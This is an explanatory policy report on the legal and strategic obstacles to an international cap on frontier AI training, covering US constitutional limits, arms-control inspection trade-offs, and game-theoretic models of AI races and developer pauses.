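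Mark and Scher's account of agency powers rests on recent Supreme Court decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Whether to limit frontier AI is plainly a major question, so an agency could not impose a limit under a general power to protect consumers or set technical standards.

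A President might try to impose a cap under the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 order on AI. Mark and Scher consider the Act a weak basis for a cap because Congress passed it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict what companies make. This also limits what a President could achieve with a sole executive agreement.

Even with clear authority, an agency could fall behind the technology. A significant rule normally goes through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each. Between them is a public comment period of 30 to 60 days, or longer for complex rules. These steps could take eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Congress can waive them, and the usual notice-and-comment procedure already exempts military and foreign affairs functions. The agency would still need to give its own reasons for the rule.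 If it merely copied a figure from the international body, a company could ask a court to strike the rule down as arbitrary.

Developers would have procedural rights too. The government usually has to give a company a hearing before revoking its licence, though courts have allowed officials to act first in emergencies, for example to seize diseased food. If a regulator had evidence of an imminent threat, it could probably stop a training run at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

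### Code, weights and published research

Courts have not decided whether the First Amendment protects AI development. The leading case on software is *Bernstein*, in which a researcher challenged a rule that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal district court ruled for him in 1996, as did an appeals court in 1999. Mark and Scher interpret the appeals decision as protecting source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, because researchers used it to exchange ideas. They say the court did not extend this protection to object code, the version that instructs a machine. The Supreme Court never took up the case, and later courts have looked closely at what a program does as well as what it communicates.

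Mark and Scher conclude from this that AI training algorithms are probably protected speech, since engineers write, discuss and teach them. Model weights are probably not protected, because nobody exchanges ideas by reading billions of numbers whose meaning even specialists mostly cannot explain.

The distinction is sensible, but a court could reject it. Jess Miers of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued at an expert session that people make editorial choices at many stages, including when they select data and decide how to train a model. Brookings summarised the session in *Constitutional Constraints on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer could say that the weights embody those choices. Users may also have a right to speak with a model's help and to read its output. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought at the same session that the best reading of *Bernstein*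 was that code is sometimes speech.

The government would have the most trouble defending a ban on publishing AI research. Mark and Scher compare such a ban to the Atomic Energy Act, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Similar secrecy for AI would mean stopping people from publishing their own work, which is a prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified stopping them. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

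Mark and Scher found one case in which a court upheld a restraint on publishing nuclear information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. The judge had evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, and Mark and Scher doubt that a prediction about future AI would be enough to justify a similar restraint.

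A licence to train or release a model is easier to defend. Even if courts treat it as a restraint on speech, it can survive if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to a judge and the government must justify each refusal. But if the regulator tests whether a model writes instructions for a biological weapon, a court may decide that the licence depends on the content of speech. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could show this, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof that the groups were about to attack.

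### Why a cap differs from a ban on publishing

A cap on compute should be easier to defend than either. It limits how many operations a company may perform on its chips, regardless of what the resulting model would output. Engineers could still publish their methods and argue that the cap is foolish. Courts are more tolerant of laws like this. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the law helped the government run the draft and did not target his message.

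Developers would have a serious reply based on a 1983 case, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though the tax took no account of what they printed. They could argue that chips are to a language model what paper is to a newspaper. However, the court objected that Minnesota had singled out the press, so a cap that covered every large training run, including those for weather forecasting or drug design, would be safer than one that covered only models that produce text.

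The same distinction creates a practical problem. If researchers remain free to publish better training methods, the models allowed under a given cap will become more capable each year. The treaty would then have to rely on lowering the cap, which an international body cannot do by itself under American law.

### The free-speech objection

McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute and Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, object to AI treaties partly because a global accord limiting what AI systems can do could also limit what people can say and learn with them (McBride and Thierer, *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, 2025). Countries disagree about what a "safe" or "fair" model is, and other governments might press the United States to give up some First Amendment protection for speech in advance, as a condition of agreement.

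The best objection to a treaty that would limit First Amendment rights is that American negotiators have no power to surrender them. Rotunda describes a 1981 Supreme Court hearing on the agreement that freed American hostages in Iran. Justice Rehnquist asked whether the United States would be liable if the agreement had said that no American should criticise the Ayatollah. The lawyer defending the agreement said yes, and Rotunda reports that the court rejected that argument. Under *Reid v. Covert*, a judge would strike down a law that censored AI systems in violation of the First Amendment, even if a treaty called for it.

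The Senate can also refuse an offending clause before the country joins. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit war propaganda and certain kinds of hateful advocacy. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 with a reservation that it would not restrict free speech to comply.

McBride and Thierer's objection is strongest against an agreement on what models may say, and much weaker against a cap on compute. It also points to pressure that courts cannot easily stop. If foreign governments demand restrictions as a condition of selling in their markets, American companies may apply the same restrictions at home, and a judge would have no American law to strike down. But foreign governments can do this without a treaty, and McBride and Thierer describe how the European Union already exports its digital rules.

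## Would states open AI that serves defence and intelligence to inspectors?

A government can have the legal power to admit inspectors and still not want to. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons mainly because of the trade-off between transparency and security.

### When no level of inspection works

Coe and Vaynman base their argument on a game between two states. State B can try to arm in secret, and state A can monitor B. In each period, an attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, A finds out immediately but has to offer B better terms in their disputes. If it fails, A notices the attempt with probability τ. This probability is low when A relies on spies and satellites, and higher when B admits inspectors. A can respond with sanctions, counter-arming or war, all of which are costly.

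An agreement saves both sides these costs. A gives B part of the saving as a reward for not arming, and withdraws it if B cheats. Leaving out the discount for future gains, B can be trusted to comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where S is the total value the agreement saves and G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. The left side is the largest possible reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is what B expects to gain from an attempt, minus its cost. With invented values of S = 10, G = 60, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 5, so A needs at least a 44% chance of noticing a failed attempt. If spies and satellites cannot provide that, A will insist on inspections.

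The more A's inspectors learn about B, the better A would do in a conflict with B. Beyond some point, A would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. To find that point, Coe and Vaynman add what A could get by turning on B during the inspections to what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the sum exceeds the total value available for the two states to divide, no bargain can satisfy both.

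No level of inspection works if A needs a higher τ to be reassured than B can safely allow. In the example, if inspections became unsafe for B above 35%, the two states would not reach an agreement, although both would gain from one. A less revealing inspection method that was safe up to 50% would make an agreement possible.

In the model, the two states always reach an agreement if inspections reveal nothing that a rival could exploit, however tempting it is to cheat. A strong motive to race therefore does not rule out a treaty by itself. But Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know what successful arming would be worth, and that monitoring never produces a false alarm. Neither assumption suits AI, because experts disagree about how much power a more capable model would give a state, and a large training run for weather forecasting might look suspicious from outside.

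### Spies among the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN sent inspectors to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Koblentz, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

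The sites inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam Hussein to open. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and the resulting suspicion contributed to the 2003 invasion. The inspectors had reason to press hard. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

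An international body should in principle remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets, because it can inspect everything and tell other governments only whether the state complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the body. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the UN, but Saddam Hussein still had good reason not to trust them.

States have also refused inspections in order to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors revealed "the bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit battleships. These took years to build and spies could easily count them, so inspections were unnecessary. The powers never agreed limits on military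 aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making them.

Coe and Vaynman's three main cases (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The evidence is most convincing where leaders gave the reason themselves, as in the Iraqi recordings and the British Cabinet papers, but it does not show that the trade-off always decides the outcome. Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence policy, finds that states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Like Coe and Vaynman, however, it holds that these agreements must balance transparency against secrecy.

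### The exits the United States kept

The United States accepts international inspections of its chemical and nuclear sites but has kept the right to refuse some of them. Although the Chemical Weapons Convention contains no national security veto, section 6727 of the U.S. Code lets the President deny a chemical weapons inspection of any facility after determining that it "may pose a threat" to national security. The refusal must be consistent with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but the section does not require proof of the threat.

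The United States can keep some sites from nuclear inspectors under its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than ordinary safeguards do. According to NRC's *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the US nuclear regulator, the American text is nearly identical to the model for states without nuclear weapons, apart from an article exempting sites of "direct national security significance". The text reproduced in the guide also gives the United States a right to managed access, which lets the host control what inspectors see, for example by covering equipment or choosing their route.

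Congress interpreted the exclusion broadly. It found in *22 USC 8101* that the United States will not allow inspections of such sites or declare any information about them, so the IAEA need not learn that a site exists. A separate subchapter of the U.S. Code, *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, requires American officials to accompany the inspectors at all times. It also requires the President to assess the counterintelligence risks at least every five years. Another provision of the Code restricts wide-area environmental sampling, which might detect activity at excluded sites. A US Department of Defense instruction (DoD, 2019) sets out how the department's officials apply the exclusion and manage access near sensitive sites.

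These exemptions do little harm to nuclear safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States have nuclear weapons, so an IAEA inspector who cannot enter an American weapons plant is not missing a violation. Congress described the country's participation as "completely voluntary", and the model protocol gives no such exemption to states without nuclear weapons.

If a cap on AI training applied to the United States and China as well as everyone else, a data centre excluded from inspection could host the training that the treaty prohibits. Ten thousand chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month and would exceed a cap of 10²⁶ in less than ten months.

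### One model for customers and spies

Some technologies with both civilian and military uses are easier to control than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this depends on how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. When the uses look alike, as they do with AI, inspectors have to look more closely, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used, as AI is.

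On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two products share one underlying model, and Mythos has fewer restrictions on dangerous uses. An inspector who examined Fable's weights would therefore also be examining the model behind Mythos.

Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had provided an earlier version of Mythos to more than 40 companies and organisations. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, was already using it, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

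In early June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) described a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the original Financial Times story, adds that it was unclear whether the agency was using the engineers or the model in actual hacking operations.

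Inspections would be risky even if the model played only a supporting role. An inspector who tested its hacking abilities would learn something about what the NSA could do with it. Test records might be even more sensitive. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports an American official's account of an exercise in which the model found weaknesses in secret government networks. A foreign government that obtained the results would know where to attack.

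### What Washington did in 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter ordering the suspension came from the Commerce Department.

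The order affected the government too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported on 24 June that some NSA staff could no longer use the new model. Two days later the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

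The order lasted only 18 days, but its legal basis matters for inspections. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's letter ending the controls, which had covered any "deemed export". American law uses this term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Under a similar order, Anthropic would need a licence to let an international inspector from Brazil or India use the model, even in its San Francisco offices. A law carrying out an AI treaty would therefore have to authorise inspectors' access in advance to prevent a President from quickly ending it.

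Anthropic objected to how the government acted, not to government oversight, and wanted a transparent process set out in law. When the controls ended, it promised designated government partners earlier access to models important to national security, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research. Frontier developers can evidently open their models to inspectors, but the US government objected in June to foreigners having access.

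The second episode concerned encryption, which protects bank accounts and private messages. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three agreed.

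In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat. They said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. The NSA then disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

Whatever the agency asked for, the companies and the government kept the findings secret for months. International inspectors with full access to the companies' research during those months would have learned of weaknesses in encryption that much of the world relied on. One disloyal inspector could have passed them to a government that wanted to use them. But every other country relied on the same encryption without knowing of the danger, and a trusted international body could have warned them sooner.

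VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. This weakens the argument that nobody could inspect frontier AI safely. It also means other governments would be negotiating with a country that already inspects models in secret.

### Limits in Europe and China

The European Union could not open its members' military AI to inspectors on its own authority. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Another treaty provision lets a member withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. An AI agreement covering defence would therefore need the consent of each government whose sites it opened to inspection.

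The EU's AI Act follows the same division. It does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private company. The Act's preamble explains that a system sold for both military and civilian purposes still falls under the Act, although its military use does not. A French company that supplied one system to hospitals and to the army would have to comply for the hospital version, but a European regulator could not use the Act to examine what the army did with the system.

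The EU's highest court also ruled, in *Privacy International* (2020), that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The case concerned a British rule that made telephone and internet companies hand over data to intelligence agencies. By similar reasoning, a government could not exempt a company's whole civilian business just because the army was one of its customers.

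Chinese law restricts disclosure more broadly. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, lets officials classify information about science and technology as well as defence. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to get official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies. Since 2023 the Counter-Espionage Law has covered the illegal supply of documents or data related to "national security and interests", a phrase broad enough to worry any engineer questioned by a foreign inspector about a training run.

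These laws would not stop China's leaders from admitting inspectors. Officials can approve disclosures, the legislature can change the law, and China already receives inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But outsiders would doubt the domestic supervision behind an inspection. China's main internet regulator, which reviews public AI services before their launch, is also an office of the Communist Party. If the leadership ordered a secret training run, the regulator certifying the company's records would answer to the leaders who ordered it. Chinese companies also have a legal duty to assist the intelligence services.

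Coe and Vaynman's model suggests why government secrecy makes an agreement harder. When other governments cannot rely on a free press, courts or an independent regulator, they need more intrusive inspections to be as confident that a state is complying. A secretive government also has more to lose from such inspections, because less about it is already public.

### Can managed access protect the secrets?

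Supporters of inspections reply that inspectors need to see much less than critics assume. The best evidence is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. Coe and Vaynman describe how the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

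In the second round of talks, the United States proposed access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments knew that some violations might go undetected, but each judged the remaining risk acceptable.

A cap on training compute suits the same approach. Inspectors would need to know only how many operations the chips had performed, not the weights, the training data or the purpose of the run, so a government could keep its military uses secret. Whether engineers can measure the number of operations reliably is a separate technical question.

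Managed access would work less well for a rule about what a model can do. The host's own staff could run an agreed test and show the inspectors only whether the model passed. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the staff were testing the model the armed forces used, not a weaker copy. Checking this more thoroughly would bring them closer to the secrets that managed access is meant to protect.

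Reciprocal inspections would help, because each government could expel the other's inspectors if its own were turned away. But they would not remove the trade-off. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend their model to two states that can both arm, and their main results still hold. A leading country would also worry that inspectors might help a rival catch up, while one that was behind might worry, as Britain did, about revealing its weakness.

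Governments would also have to accept a narrower exclusion than the one in the Additional Protocol. They could keep inspectors away from military models and software, but they would have to let someone measure the compute in military data centres, or at least agree to limit the number of chips there. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 hidden chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, only roughly an eighth of a 10²⁶ cap. But excluding an entire military data centre with tens of thousands of chips would make the cap unenforceable against the governments with the most reason to break it.

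## Why would a developer keep racing if it thinks racing is dangerous?

A developer might still expect to do better by breaking the limit, even if inspections protected every secret. Some heads of AI companies say they would rather slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so difficult. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, offers more than one answer.

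### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers must each choose between holding back and racing. The table shows one developer's payoff for each combination of choices, in invented units where more is better. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, the developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So the developer does better by racing whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects, questioned separately, who each gain by betraying the other. Promises don't help, because each developer would gain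 by breaking its promise even if it trusted the other completely.

Now suppose the two agree to hold back, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, early enough for the other developer to start racing too. A cheat who is caught ends up in a mutual race, worth 1, while one who escapes gets 4. On average, cheating yields

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p

Holding back yields a payoff of 3, so it is the better choice once p, the chance that inspectors catch cheating in time, exceeds 1/3. The inspectors do not need to fine anyone, because the end of the agreement is punishment enough. But this calculation assumes that the other developer will comply. If a developer thinks its rival is only 50% likely to comply, p must exceed 1/2 for holding back to be the better choice, because the developer might also discover the rival's cheating too late.

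The answer changes if the prize is larger. If an undetected cheat gets 100 instead of 4, cheating yields 100 − 99p, and holding back is better only if inspectors catch about 98% of cheats in time. The objection therefore depends largely on the belief that even a short lead in AI would be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind might never catch up, so any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a close race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, quotes his argument to dispute it.

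### The stag hunt

A developer that wins by neglecting safety might lose control of its own system, which would harm the winner as well as everyone else. We can represent this risk by lowering the sole racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and leaving the other payoffs unchanged. The developer now prefers to hold back if its rival does, since 3 is more than 2, but it still prefers to race if its rival races.

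This game is a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, so any hunter who doubts the others goes after a rabbit instead. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. If the developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back yields 3q on average and racing yields 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to do the same (q > 1/2).

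Neither developer wants to cheat on a partner it trusts, so inspections here serve to warn each developer in time if its partner is cheating. If inspectors catch half of all cheating early enough for the other side to respond, restraint is the better choice whenever q exceeds 1/4.

Trust is harder with more rivals. If one racer can spoil the result for everyone who holds back, the developer's choice depends on the chance that all its rivals hold back. If each of four rivals is 80% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 41%, and the developer should race.

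### How much safety would a racing team give up?

Real developers also choose how carefully to race. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres on this choice, and many later studies build on it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

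Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting its safety level by a tiny amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. On the other hand, it wins with probability 1/n, and then faces an extra risk of disaster of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(en)

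or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more. They take more when μ is large, because cutting corners then matters less than skill.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capabilities, and when they know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

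| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these examples, more information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, whereas a team that knows nothing has to weigh a certain loss of safety against an uncertain advantage. But when enmity and μ are both low, teams can be safer knowing all the capabilities than knowing only their own. If teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high, adding teams reduces the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks.

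### Should rivals know more about each other?

If information makes races more dangerous, an international body that published what its inspectors learned could do harm. But Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the model, so a lead raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it.

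One study found that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and states that discover they are close cut back on safety. The second effect is larger only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, states are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

In their historical examples, information about a rival could either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race, but the public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 sped up the American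 space programme. These examples illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit.

Inspectors could also report whether a rival has stopped, which is more useful than reporting its capabilities. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms deciding when to stop developing a technology that becomes riskier as it advances. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from further progress, they stop at a definite point. If there is too long a delay, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall behind before its rival noticed. The same may happen if each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who would never stop.

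When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that even faster monitoring removes this problem.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when AI capabilities get ahead of safety. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is moderate, racing and pacing themselves are both stable outcomes for the firms, and when it is high, only pacing is. Faster safety research favours pacing, but secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can build a large lead before its rival can respond.

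Together, these results favour a body that tells each developer whether the others are keeping to the limit, including in their unreleased work, but does not publish a ranking of who is ahead.

### Which game describes AI?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that one model can produce both games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most kinds of mental work. In their model, the country that builds it first gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates by neglecting risks. Two cautious countries have an even chance of being first. If one accelerates, the cautious one's chance falls to x, so accelerating against a cautious rival gains a country

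(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If a country's gain from accelerating alone is more than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is less than c, they are in a stag hunt, where mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 produces a stag hunt.

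Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish cheating in the next round. But AGI might arrive in any round and end the game. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier when AGI seems a long way off and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who wants to win because they expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to risk war between great powers and loss of control over the AI.

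*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for states to have reason to pause. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state does. By its formulas, if two equally capable states are fairly certain that superintelligence is possible and the loser gets nothing, mutual restraint becomes stable when a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause even if its rival races. When one state is well ahead, the leader can also pause while the other races to overtake it.

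The study's assumption that pausing removes all the risk favours restraint. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which also favours restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race when coming second is bad enough, however large the shared disaster would be. Much depends on whether one developer's restraint makes a disaster less likely. A developer that expects its rival to build equally dangerous AI anyway will see little point in stopping, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

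Hunter Ash, a critic of AI treaties quoted in the LessWrong post, argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if attacked. But if a rival secretly builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, Ash says, the other side has already lost. On this view, holding back makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%.

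The post's reply is that how likely disaster must be to make the game a stag hunt depends on how bad it would be compared with winning. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance is enough. How bad it would be to lose does not affect this threshold, because a developer whose rival has held back cannot lose the race if it holds back too.

That is correct, but it does not fully answer Ash, because a stag hunt requires more trust when losing is worse. If the sole pauser's payoff in the earlier example were −100 instead of 0, mutual restraint would still be stable, but a developer should hold back only if it is 99% sure its rival will. If inspectors caught 90% of cheats in time, 84% certainty would be enough. Someone whose greatest fear is losing can therefore accept that AI is a stag hunt and still refuse to stop without very good inspections.

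### Can talk of a race start one?

In a stag hunt, both sides may race only because each expects the other to. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four main assumptions behind calls for the United States to race, one of which is that somebody else is racing or soon will be. A government that acts on this belief gives its rivals a reason to believe the same. The American missile build-up began with a mistaken belief of this kind.

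Some critics of the AI race blame the rhetoric about a race for creating it. They have a point if AI is a stag hunt, where each developer would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would race even if it were sure the others wouldn't. Even in a stag hunt, softer language alone would not reassure a developer whose rivals are already spending heavily on larger models, because that spending is better evidence of their plans than their speeches are.

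### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured the payoffs in these games, so the models can show what follows from a belief about AI but not whether the belief is true. They also treat a company or country as a single decision-maker, although investors, engineers and executives want different things. Roussel and colleagues note that politicians facing an election may care more about the next few years than about their country's long-term interest. A reader of the LessWrong post added that leaders who hope AI will cure ageing might personally accept risks that would be bad for everyone else.

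A developer that pauses alone might also fare better than the examples assume. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow China too. If so, an American pause would give up less of the lead than the objection suggests.

Most of these models also assume that the players agree about the danger, but real developers disagree. Suppose one developer trusts its own safety methods and still expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone, while its more worried rival expects 2. The confident developer races whatever the other does. The worried one knows this and races too, since it would get 1 from racing and 0 from holding back. Both end up in a race that one of them would have avoided, and further warnings to the worried developer would not change the outcome.

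## Have leading developers ever paused on their own?

The racing models depend on what developers believe, and their conduct is better evidence of this than their speeches. News reports use "pause" for several different things. A promise to pause doesn't constrain a developer until it has to be kept. A delayed release reduces sales, but the developer can keep training and can use the unreleased model in its own research. A halt in training directly slows the development of more capable AI. The US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, so it wasn't a voluntary pause of any kind.

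### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready or stop, whatever its rivals did. The company's summary of its 2024 revision still includes a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

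Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. It cited a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that paused while others continued without strong protections would lose its ability to do safety research, and the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

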